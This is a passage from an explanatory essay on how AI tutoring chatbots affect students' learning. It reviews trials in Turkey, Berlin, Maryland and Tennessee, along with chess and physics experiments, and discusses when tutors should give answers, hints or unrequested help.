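| | Success rate | Learning per problem | Minutes per problem | Learning per minute |
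|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, alone | 40% | 0.58 | 2.20 | 0.26 |
| Novice, with help | 90% | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| Stronger student, alone | 90% | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Stronger student, with help | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Help raises a novice's rate of learning by about 70% and cuts a stronger student's by about a third. Based on these figures, students should start working alone once they can solve between 65% and 71% of the problems unaided. If a student goes from solving 40% unaided to 90% in two weeks, the right amount of help changes just as quickly, so help should be withdrawn gradually as students improve, which is known as fading.

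In the table, the novice learns less from each problem with help (0.47 units) than without it (0.58). She learns more overall with help only because she finishes each problem sooner and can do more of them. On a ten-equation worksheet, she learns 5.8 units in 22 minutes alone, or 4.7 units in 10.5 minutes with help, so if she stops when the worksheet is done, she has saved time but learned less.

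The formula's weakness is that nobody can look up its values. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for one kind of help, the spacing of practice over time, and reported progress on others, such as the mix of worked examples and problems. In these models, more help increases learning up to a point and then reduces it. That point depends on numbers that a teacher can only guess, and a chatbot that helps Hannah at home has even less information.

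### Worked examples and productive failure

A *worked example* is a problem with its full solution written out, which the student studies instead of solving. Beginners often learn more from worked examples than from practice, even though the examples give away the answer. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had only solved problems. The usual explanation is that beginners who are trying to find the next step have little attention left for noticing why the steps work. A student who doesn't know what to do with a bracket may therefore learn more from studying three worked examples than from trying three problems and getting them wrong.

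The benefit of worked examples can reverse as students improve. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that trade apprentices learned better from worked examples at first, but from solving problems once they had more experience. Researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*. A student who already knows a step spends time reading about it without learning anything new.

*Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared four kinds of teaching material that gave students different amounts of help. Students learned about equally from all four, but worked examples took the least time and mental effort. The researchers did not find that any of the materials suited students with high or low prior knowledge better. They suspected that generous feedback had evened out the groups, so they reduced it and repeated the experiment. Students again learned about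 equally from all the materials, and much faster from worked examples. Since worked examples saved time but did not increase learning, a school would benefit only if students spent the saved time on something useful.

Language models can write worked examples on demand. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 learners, in which people who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% and people who got no help improved by 1.85%. The help consisted of worked solutions, so these learners improved even though they were shown the answers. But the comparison was with getting no help, which is easy to improve on.

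*Productive failure* is the best argument for making students try first. Manu Kapur, who introduced the idea in 2008, had groups of Indian high-school students work on physics problems without support. Groups given loosely defined problems struggled more than groups given well-defined ones, but their members did better when they later solved problems individually. In the version Kapur later developed, students attempt a problem they have not been taught to solve, usually fail, and are then taught the standard method. The attempt shows them what they don't know, so they are better prepared to understand what the method is for.

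In the formula, productive failure means that failing is worth more than 0.3. With the invented numbers, it would have to be worth about 0.97, nearly as much as success, for the novice to learn faster alone than with help. An evening of failed homework with no explanation afterwards seems unlikely to teach that much. It is more plausible if Hannah's teacher starts the next morning's lesson with the mistakes the class made. A tutor that lets her fail and then asks another question leaves out that lesson.

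Despite the long dispute, these findings can be combined fairly easily. Hannah could try an equation for a few minutes, read a full solution when she gets stuck, and then solve a similar equation with the solution out of sight. She would see the solution when she could learn from it, and the second equation would test whether she had.

### The Turkish experiment

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students can simply ask for answers. They worked with nearly a thousand maths students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

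Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Students then practised on problems their teachers had written and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice answers right even if they didn't understand them.

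The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, within the limits of the timetable. One group practised with the textbook and notes. The second, called GPT Base, also had a chat window running on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The researchers put the problem in the model's system prompt and instructed it to help the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The third group, GPT Tutor, had the same chat window with a much longer prompt, which Bastani and colleagues print in full in an earlier version of the paper. This prompt included the correct solution, the mistakes that teachers expected and how to respond to each. The researchers also instructed the model to ask for the student's working before helping, to start with as little information as possible and never to give the full solution, though it could confirm a correct answer. A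 teacher and a member of staff made sure that students opened nothing else.

On the practice problems, students with only books scored 28 out of 100 on average. GPT Base raised this by 14 points (48%) and GPT Tutor by 36 points (127%). On the exam, the books-only group averaged 32. The GPT Base group scored 5.4 points lower (about 0.2 SD), which is the 17% fall that newspapers and later papers quote. The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points lower, which is too small to distinguish from no difference. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

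GPT Base probably did harm either by misleading students with wrong answers or by letting them avoid thinking. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong. But when its reasoning had been wrong, they did no worse on the matching exam problem than the other GPT Base results would predict, so the errors had not taught them false methods. Arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch than errors in reasoning, yet both lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that students were copying without reading.

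In the chat logs, students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step. GPT Base students did not realize they had learned less, and GPT Tutor students overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The trial of GPT Base and GPT Tutor is strong evidence that giving students a chatbot that hands over answers, while marking the work they do with it, can reduce learning. It is weaker evidence for a rule against giving answers. GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but unlike GPT Base it was also given the correct solutions and typical mistakes, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from each difference. The trial also had no group in which the tutor gave a correct worked solution and then set a similar problem. Current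 models would solve nearly all of these problems correctly, so their solutions would be more useful to students who read them, but copying them would also earn higher marks.

The formula helps explain why the novices did worse with help. Students who score 28% alone should gain the most from help, but they didn't. The invented numbers assumed that a success with help produces half as much learning as one without it. If a copied answer produces only a tenth as much, the novice learns about 0.10 units a minute with help, well below the 0.26 she manages alone. Copying doesn't explain the GPT Tutor result, because those students mostly weren't copying. They did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook but learned about the same amount, even though teachers had prepared material for every problem.

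### Asking questions about a textbook

Before collecting any data for *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) wrote down their prediction that making students wait for help would protect them from this kind of shortcut, but the prediction was wrong.

In a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, 334 university students studied passages from an introductory economics textbook. Everyone read one passage and took a baseline test, then had 25 minutes with a second passage. A control group of 112 had only the text. Another 102 also had a chatbot running on GPT-4 that drew on the course material. The remaining 120 had only the text for the first ten minutes, then got the chatbot as well. All of them then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the chatbot, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

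Students who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than the control group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which could easily be chance. The gap between continuous and delayed access was 0.21 SD, with a p-value of 0.066, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 7 times in 100 if the delay made no real difference. The usual cut-off is 5 in 100, so the result is suggestive, although the paper's abstract calls it significant. It casts doubt on the idea that a compulsory delay helps, but it doesn't show that delay does harm.

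The chat logs suggest a reason. Students with continuous access read first anyway, asked a few questions and gradually asked more. Students who had waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chatbot became available, and Fischer and colleagues think this interrupted their reading. The gains were largest among students who did poorly on the baseline test, and among those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction.

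The Turkish and Berlin results conflict less than they seem to. A student with a maths problem can copy the answer and hand it in, but a student reading about economics has nothing to hand in, and only the test at the end counts. If she asks the chatbot what a term means and it tells her, it hasn't done the task for her. If it had refused, she would have had to hunt for the meaning in the passage, which would probably have taught her little.

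The study is limited as evidence about schools because the students were adults, had no phones or notes to distract them, and took the test minutes after studying. A thirteen-year-old working alone at home might ask before reading.

### Hints and answers in physics

*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week experiments, with 387 high-school students in all, that come closer to comparing hints with answers.

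In one experiment, 121 students had to use a system that recommended material suited to each of them. Low-achieving students who got AI-written hints improved by 0.67 SD. Middle-achieving students who got the ordinary workbook answers did worse by 0.54 SD. High achievers gained nothing in physics, and their scores for managing their own learning fell by 0.48 SD. In the other experiment, 266 students could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted. High achievers improved by 0.38 SD with no loss of autonomy, while lower achievers' autonomy scores fell by 0.38 SD. The fall was largest, at 0.55 SD, in the part of the questionnaire that overlaps with self-management.

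The results for the weakest and strongest students fit the formula. Weak students often fail when they work alone, so a hint saves them a lot of time. Strong students do badly when a system imposes help they don't need, but can do well when they choose to get help, presumably because they ask only when they are stuck. The fall among middle achievers is harder to explain. A workbook answer often gives the result without showing why each step follows, so it may have given these students something to check against or copy without teaching them the way a worked example would.

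Individual numbers from these experiments are too unreliable to base a policy on. Splitting 121 students into three achievement levels leaves about forty in each, and fewer once they are also divided by type of feedback. Effects found in groups that small often shrink in repeat studies. With scores and autonomy measured at every level, one or two effects would probably look significant by chance. The pattern most worth testing again is that students who benefit most from help may also lose independence when they control that help.

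### Tutors that last a whole course

In a Harvard study published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics undergraduates one topic at home with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-run class, swapping the two formats for half the students. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, typically in less time. The tutor's prompt included full solutions written by staff, and the tutor went through them one step at a time.

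Kestin made modest claims for the tutor. He told Barshay, an education reporter, that AI is good at introducing new material because this requires little knowledge of the individual student. When he tried the tutor as a homework assistant, he saw promising signs for basic problems but not for advanced ones. Some of the gain may also come from students being able to stop and go back, since a class of a hundred has to move at one speed. Comparing the tutor with a recorded lecture that students could pause would have tested this.

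A trial at the University of Maryland found the opposite. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025, and randomly chose which instructors' students got an AI tutor inside the course website. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, explains why random assignment matters. When instructors choose how to use AI, their choice is related to who they are and what they teach, so comparing their classes shows little about the tool's effect.

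In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this estimate is less certain. Students' recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD, and they were active on the course site on fewer days. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university as for other students.

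Liu and colleagues also sorted what students asked for. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. This is limited evidence against giving answers, because instructors could choose between a mode that taught directly and one that tutored, and the average effect mixes the two. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of what students can do unaided. If a course gives marks for discussion posts and quizzes, students who take part less will get lower grades even if they understand the material just as well. The fall in participation is the firmer finding, and it suggests that a tutor can do harm by replacing other things that were helping students learn, including the instructor.

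A month later, another trial gave instructors a larger role. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that classes using AI tools designed by their own instructors improved by 0.32 SD more than comparison classes, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the testing was supervised and done with pen and paper, so students could not have used chatbots to raise their scores on those tests. Teachers who design a tool have presumably thought about which parts of the work students need to do themselves. But the trial does not separate the effect of the tools' design from the effect of the instructors' enthusiasm and attention.

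Younger students may respond differently. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares two studies by the same researcher. In the first, an AI assistant lowered college students' grades, while in the second there were hints that a little AI-supported maths practice helped struggling middle school students. The evidence of gains is weak, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the Maryland result to twelve-year-olds.

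### Why the results differ

The kind of task probably matters most. When students have to produce an answer for marking, as in the Turkish maths sessions, a tutor that supplies it removes the practice. They still get the practice when the tutor's answer is an explanation that helps them with a larger task, as in the Berlin reading sessions. Teachers can change which situation students are in without changing the tutor. For example, if homework earns no marks but a short test the next day does, students can't raise their marks by copying the homework.

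Prior knowledge matters too. The formula predicts that weaker students should get more help, and in Berlin and in the first physics experiment weaker students did gain most. But the Turkish chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students only during practice, not on the exam. Weaker students need help more often and may be worse at using it, because judging which part of a solution to study takes some knowledge of the subject. They can improve at this. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, gave two groups of university students in Tehran the same chatbot for a statistics course and trained one group to ask for reasoning and small hints. The trained students put the reasoning ahead of the final answer in all of their practice chats, while the others did so in 22%. The trained students also seemed to do better on quizzes without help, but only 37 students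 finished, and the quiz comparison grouped them by how they had used the chatbot, not by whether they had been trained, so it can't show that the training caused the difference.

A less reliable approach is to look at which students ask for the most help and how they do later. *On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor* (Gold and Geng, 2024) did this with 127 students on a data science course at Boston University. The tutor had the homework solutions but had to answer every message with a question. It rarely leaked an answer, and a reviewer rated most of its exchanges as very helpful. But students who asked too many questions did worse on the midterm exams, even after the researchers accounted for how much programming they already knew.

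Students who ask a tutor the most questions may do badly because asking harms them, or they may ask because they are already lost. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) used three methods to analyse whether a reading tutor's help worked. Two showed that help hurt students, while the third, which tried to estimate what each student already knew, showed that it helped both at the time and later. A school that finds its heaviest users doing badly should therefore be slow to blame the tutor.

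Age is the factor with the least evidence, since most of these experiments used adults. The Berlin gains went mainly to people who could control their own attention, which children are still learning to do. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, is one of the few large trials with younger students. All of them used a maths practice program, but only some got AI help with it. Those students worked more slowly, whereas help saved time in the invented example. They attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right. The slower pace could be worthwhile if they spent the extra time thinking about their mistakes, but a teacher who judged the program by how many questions students finished would conclude that it had failed.

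Short and long studies also measure different things. In a one-hour experiment, students cannot stop going to office hours or get used to having help, so the harm that Liu and colleagues found has no time to appear, and neither does any benefit that builds up slowly. Pooled results are mixed on how much study length matters. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 133 studies and found that language models helped knowledge and skills most when they acted as tutors over a sustained period. Gains in autonomy were fragile and came only from small, long studies. But *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled university studies, found no significant difference by length of study, subject or type of task.

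The choice of comparison group alone can change a study's result. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and with no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. Students gained about equally from AI and from human tutors. It would be equally accurate to call this a success or to say that the AI added nothing to what a person does. Kestin compared his tutor with a good class, and the Turkish researchers compared theirs with a textbook. Huang and colleagues left out every study whose control group also used a language model, so their average can't show whether a tutor that gives answers teaches more or less than one that withholds them. Testing this would require two tutors that have the same information about solutions and common mistakes, and differ only in whether they will show a student the answer.

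## Who decides when help is given

A tutor can give the right kind of help at the wrong moment. The student can choose the moment by asking, the software can choose it by opening a chat as soon as she gets something wrong, or the school can choose it by putting the tutor on the timetable. Most products mix these arrangements, and the differences show mainly when a student doesn't ask for help. If she has to ask and never does, she can get every equation wrong for a term without getting any help from the tutor, which would not happen if the chat opened by itself.

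### A button that showed the best move

Leaving the decision to students seems safest when they want to learn, so Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited people who clearly did. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025) describes their 12-week experiment with members of chess clubs. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), the 216 players all had at least a year's training, and about half were 18 or younger. The researchers paid them $10 plus bonuses of up to $150, and the players' coaches reminded them to practise.

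Everyone used the same app at home and played against a chess engine set to their own level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app told the player that a best move existed, without saying which. After the player moved, it confirmed the choice or revealed the better move and explained it. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, has screenshots of this option.

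Both groups learned more than players who never had the app. But players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by only 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine.

Poulidis thinks the help button did harm in two ways, one of which was letting players skip the struggle that teaches them something. They did better in training games but worse when tested without help, and the worse test results came from requests about positions that were difficult but within their reach. Requests about trivial positions, or ones far beyond them, made little difference. That fits the explanation, since a player learns little from finding an obvious move and would not have found a very hard one anyway.

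Having the button also led players to play 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made them feel they had accomplished less. Playing less probably accounts for under half of the lost improvement. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%, but players with the button gained 30%.

The players understood what was happening. One told the researchers that the button would not win games against people later on. Yet requests rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the twelfth. When the researchers asked players with the button what training they would choose in future, the most popular answer, from 40%, was no tips at all. Glessmer takes this as a wish to have the temptation removed. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents an economic model in which such a wish makes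 sense. It considers junior researchers who can use AI to succeed now but learn less by doing as a result. An extra option normally can't make anyone worse off, but a tempting one can if self-control takes effort, even when the person never takes the option. In the same model, AI sometimes leads people to build more skill, so temptation alone doesn't show that people are better off without AI.

The more motivated players, who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, still lost something from having the button, but much less than the others. Skill did not offer the same protection, and advanced players came to over-rely on the button as beginners did. This seems at odds with the Chinese physics experiment in which Dai and colleagues found that high achievers gained from help on request. The kind of help may explain the difference, since a student who asks for an explanation still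 has to apply it, whereas a player who sees the best move only has to play it.

The experiment has a weakness as a test of who should decide, because players with the button had more control but could also see complete solutions before moving, while the others saw them only afterwards. A button that gave a hint might have done much less harm. The app also had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on performance, and if games won with the button counted towards it, players had another reason to press it. Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting requests per session. These are sensible ideas, but the experiment did not test them, and the ten-minute wait in the Berlin reading study brought no benefit.

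### The tutor that students seldom asked

The problem with Khanmigo was that students hardly asked it for anything. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, launched this tutor in 2023 and designed it to reply with hints, questions and small steps tied to the problem on the student's screen, without stating answers. At first, students had to open it themselves by clicking an icon on the exercise page or choosing a ready-made request such as "Tutor Me".

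Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The district already gave pupils who were behind in maths a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on the software. The other year groups continued with a mixture of teaching, worksheets and other maths software. Pupils did not have to volunteer, and a member of staff was in the room.

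Pupils in the Khan Academy groups gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others over both years, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year. The gains were small, but the licence cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring costs thousands of dollars.

Practice alone could explain the gains. Taryn Eames and colleagues had earlier estimated that an hour on Khan Academy without the tutor raises scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that use the time best. Pupils practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year of the trial, so practice without AI should have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. Khanmigo may still have helped, but the researchers introduced it together with the exercises and could not separate their effects. Among pupils who had both, those who mastered more skills a week improved more. After the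 researchers allowed for skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with the tutor did not improve more.

The chat records are more informative than the scores. They cover 563 pupils in the second year, and 96% of them wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low also sorted the messages by kind:

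| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or demand for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off the subject | 9.3% | a request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The largest category is hard to interpret. A pupil who types only "6 x 8" may not be trying very hard, but that is a perfectly good reply when the tutor has asked how she got 48. Pupils will give short answers to a tutor that teaches by asking small questions. The records do show, however, that pupils seldom put a question or a line of reasoning into words themselves.

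### Khan's reading and the redesign

In an interview reprinted in the Miami Herald (*Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*), Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, calls its AI tutor, Khanmigo, "a non-event" for a lot of students. He compares it to a teacher who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over: "Some will; most won't."

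Khan is more positive about the trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, where he argues that the number to remember is 0.14 SD, the estimated gain for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. He also points out that most of the comparison groups were using other maths software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy adds to the products a district already has. That point is fair, since the comparison groups in 14 of the 18 schools used such software.

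He is wrong about where the 0.14 comes from. Oreopoulos and Low took the average effect on everyone in the chosen year groups, 0.084 SD, and divided it by the share of the time that pupils were in the sessions, about 60%. He writes that they isolated the pupils who stayed in the sessions all year, but they deliberately avoided this because pupils leave when their scores improve, so those who stay are disproportionately the ones the program helped least. The calculation assumes that pupils stop benefiting when they leave. If they keep some of their gains, 0.14 is too high.

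Khan blames the tutor's low use on the difficulty of asking for help, made worse by an interface that waited for students to start the chat. On 29 January 2026, while the trial was still running, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the exercise page loaded. Students wrote to the tutor no more often than before, even after making mistakes.

A larger redesign reached school districts after the trial had ended, so the trial did not test it. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan says the tutor now prompts students to explain how they got an answer, which means they no longer need to notice that they are stuck and work out what to ask. He adds that "Students retain agency over whether they engage". The failure of the January change is a reason to wait for evidence on the redesign.

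### Software that steps in after a mistake

Oreopoulos, Low and two colleagues built a tutor that did not wait for pupils to ask for help. They tested it in the same district in an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. Each pupil used a maths program for one lesson in March 2026 and took a short test without it about a week later.

The researchers randomly assigned each pupil either an AI tutor or only the ordinary program. When pupils with the ordinary program made a mistake, it showed them a worked solution. The AI tutor led pupils through the solution step by step after their first mistake, and after later ones gave them either another walk-through or a solution to read. These pupils could also click a button for help with the first step, which offered them a choice between the right approach and a plausible misconception. The button then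 disappeared until they had tried two more questions.

A second random choice decided whether pupils could move on freely or first had to get three questions in a row right, a requirement the researchers call the *mastery* rule. They expected it to give pupils a reason to use the tutor properly, because a pupil who just got one answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next question.

On its own, the mastery rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but they did no better a week later. Some had probably guessed three answers correctly or forgotten the method, though the experiment can't show which. A "mastered" label on a school's dashboard may therefore not mean that a pupil will remember the method.

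The AI tutor seems to have helped pupils recover from mistakes. Among those under the mastery rule, it made the next attempt 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, though they took nearly three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of them got the test question on the first exercise right, against 37.0% of pupils under the same rule without the tutor. A gap this large would turn up about 6 or 7 times in 100 even if the tutor made no real difference. The two groups did about equally well on material neither had practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something.

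The gain is small, but pupils received little tutoring, and practising the first exercise at all raised scores by only about 4 points. The comparison is also tougher than most because pupils without the tutor saw full solutions. The unrequested help did reach pupils who had the tutor. Under the mastery rule, they went through an average of 2.3 walk-throughs in a single lesson, and 42% typed at least one real message about the maths. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

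### Timetabled help and a person in the room

Setting aside school time for an AI tutor does not guarantee that students will use it much. In Tennessee, it led to about half an hour of maths practice a week and very little conversation with the tutor. With younger children, it led to hardly any practice.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two reading trials in which many children left to work alone never used the AI tutor. The 355 children were in the first five years of American elementary school and were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Those left to work alone averaged 2 minutes a week in one district and 5 in the other. The tutor's maker recommends 30.

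Other children worked in small groups with a human helper, who did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and middle-school pupils in the other. Each session had ten minutes of checking in with the group, fifteen on the software and a few more discussing how it had gone. Although this left half as much time for the software, the children used it for 1 minute a week more in the first district and 4.4 in the second. They read 71% and 80% more stories, from a very low base. Over the whole trial, the helpers added about 22 minutes of reading in the first district and 98 in the second, so it is unsurprising that reading scores did not rise.

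Among the children left alone, those who used the tutor tended to be the better readers. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that adults may have excused some struggling children on purpose, but at the start everyone was supposed to take part. Leaving its use to each child therefore meant that the children who most needed practice got the least.

### What students say they want

Asking students beforehand what they hope to get from a tutor might help them use it well. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), 98 German ninth-graders, aged 14 and 15, chose their goals from a list before preparing a maths topic with a chatbot. Of these students, 83% wanted step-by-step examples, 80% wanted tips and strategies, 70% wanted to check their understanding, and only 12% wanted just the final solutions.

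In the chats, students sought understanding in about three-quarters of their requests. But those who had said they wanted explanations were no more likely than others to ask for them. The only choice that predicted behaviour was "just give me the final answers". Students who had ticked it asked for the work to be done in 46% of their requests, against 19% among the rest. Students rarely told the chatbot what they did not understand or judged whether its reply had helped.

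A language model sorted these messages and people had not yet checked its work, so the exact shares are provisional. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026), by the same researchers, studied 112 ninth-graders and checked the sorting against an expert's. Students' requests matched their goals 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. During the session, requests shifted from concepts and methods towards answers and confirmation. Students whose requests shifted the other way did better on the test they took without the chatbot, even after accounting for their earlier scores. Asking better questions may have helped them, or they may have asked better questions because they were beginning to understand.

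Scores fell between the first test and the last in both analyses, but the tests used different questions and no group worked without the chatbot, so the drop is not evidence of harm. The studies cast doubt on whether a school can respect students' wishes by asking about them once, at the start. Those wishes can change within a day, as when Hannah sincerely wants explanations at four o'clock but wants the answer at nine.

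### Ignoring the tutor's questions

A teacher reading a transcript can mistake independent thinking for laziness when a student ignores the tutor's question. In two of the chats that Neagu and colleagues scored for compliance, students did what a good maths teacher would hope for but were not scored as fully compliant. In one, the chatbot asked a student to write down the quadratic formula, and the student asked whether a different method would work, which counted as partly resisting the tutor. In the other, the chatbot had already given a complete solution, and the student replied with their own working, perhaps to check it, and received the lowest possible score.

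Neagu and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell avoidance from independence from the chat alone, because the difference lies in the student's goals, prior knowledge and deadline. They also note that ignoring a chatbot has few social consequences. Most children won't ignore a teacher's question to her face, because it is rude. Some of the engagement that human tutors get is probably politeness, so a student who answers a person but ignores a chatbot may be no lazier with the chatbot.

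What the student does next is better evidence. If Hannah ignores a question about the bracket to see what happens when she puts 14/3 back into the equation, she is directing her own work. If she ignores it and types "whats the answer", she has chosen to let the tutor direct the work. Even then, the reason may lie in the exercise. One pupil in Tennessee demanded the answer, saying the program had already marked the question wrong, so there was no point in doing it again. Given that way of marking, the objection was reasonable, and a second chance at the mark would probably have helped more than another question from the tutor.

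The chess players are a clearer case of avoidance, because they fell short of their own standards. They had joined clubs and volunteered for the training, they knew the button was bad for their chess, and many would have preferred not to have it. Removing it would have helped them do what they wanted, and they might have agreed to that if asked beforehand.

Schoolchildren are often in a different position. A pupil who never wanted to learn algebra does not act against her own goals by asking for the answer, even if she disappoints her school. The school may still be right to insist that she learn it, but it can't claim, as one could with the chess players, to be protecting her from a temptation she would like to resist. It has to argue that she needs algebra whether or not she wants it, which is harder to persuade a thirteen-year-old of. The chess result therefore gives weaker support for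 restricting pupils' access to help than it seems to, even though pupils who care less than the players did would probably press the button more.

### Help that nobody asked for

The case for software that offers help unasked is that the students who understand least find it hardest to ask. To ask a useful question, a student has to notice that she is confused, identify what confuses her and put it into words. Giving help only on request therefore favours confident students. It also treats silence as a decision not to ask, when a child who does not know she has made a mistake has not made that decision. A teacher who stops to help a pupil who is stuck does not insult her, and most people would think worse of a teacher who walked past.

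But software has much less information than that teacher. It registers a wrong answer and perhaps a long pause. It doesn't detect that the pupil is halfway through crossing out her mistake. Help she did not need may also harm her. In the two physics experiments, compulsory help seemed to harm the independence of high achievers, while help on request seemed to harm that of lower achievers. If both results hold up, any single setting for a whole class will be wrong for some pupils.

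Poulidis recommends that the system decide when to help, based on what best supports learning. This may be right for improving at chess over twelve weeks, but his experiment measured chess skill and not the ability to manage help, which students also need to learn. If the system always decides when a pupil gets help, she has no practice at deciding for herself, and she will eventually be alone with a general-purpose chatbot that answers whenever she asks.

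It matters whether the software only offers help or also requires a response. If a tutor opens after a mistake and asks Hannah how she got 14/3, she can close it in a few seconds. A program that will not let her continue until she has replied, or until she has three right in a row, takes up her evening. The more restrictive the arrangement, the better the evidence for it should be. A modest likelihood of benefit is enough to justify an offer. A gain of 3 percentage points that could still be chance is weak support for compulsion, particularly when the mastery rule alone did not improve pupils' later scores.

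Khan's redesign, as he describes it, respects this limit because students can still decline to explain their thinking. But the choice has to be real. If the tutor repeats its question each time Hannah closes the window, or her teacher marks her down for closing it, she has very little of the agency Khan mentions.

Students who cannot yet judge when they need help could instead be taught how. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that coaches people in how to ask an AI for help while they solve problems. Immediately afterwards, its users had learned about as much as people using an ordinary assistant. On a later test they had kept a gain of 1.9 points, while the other group's gain had shrunk from 1.2 points to 0.3. One user said that with ChatGPT they would have just pasted in the whole code and copied back the response. The two groups' answers to a questionnaire about managing their own learning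 did not differ. The published statistics imply only about thirty participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Coaching is also help that the student did not request, so it needs a justification. It has a better one than most unrequested help, because the student needs less coaching if it works. If an eleven-year-old never asks for help, a school could reasonably let the software decide when to give it and show her what a good question looks like, then leave more of the choice to her as she starts asking such questions herself.

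## Writing the tutor's rules for giving help

An instruction such as "use a Socratic style" leaves most of the teaching decisions to the model, including how many questions a student must answer before getting a hint and what should happen if the hint fails. Adak and colleagues report that researchers have been moving from such general prompts towards explicit rules that set how much to reveal and when, and that other people can read and check.

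### From a first question to a fresh problem

One workable set of rules has six steps. With 3(x − 2) = 12, Hannah might go through them like this.

1. *Ask what she has tried.* "What have you done so far?" Hannah sends her working, 3x − 2 = 12, and her answer, x = 14/3.
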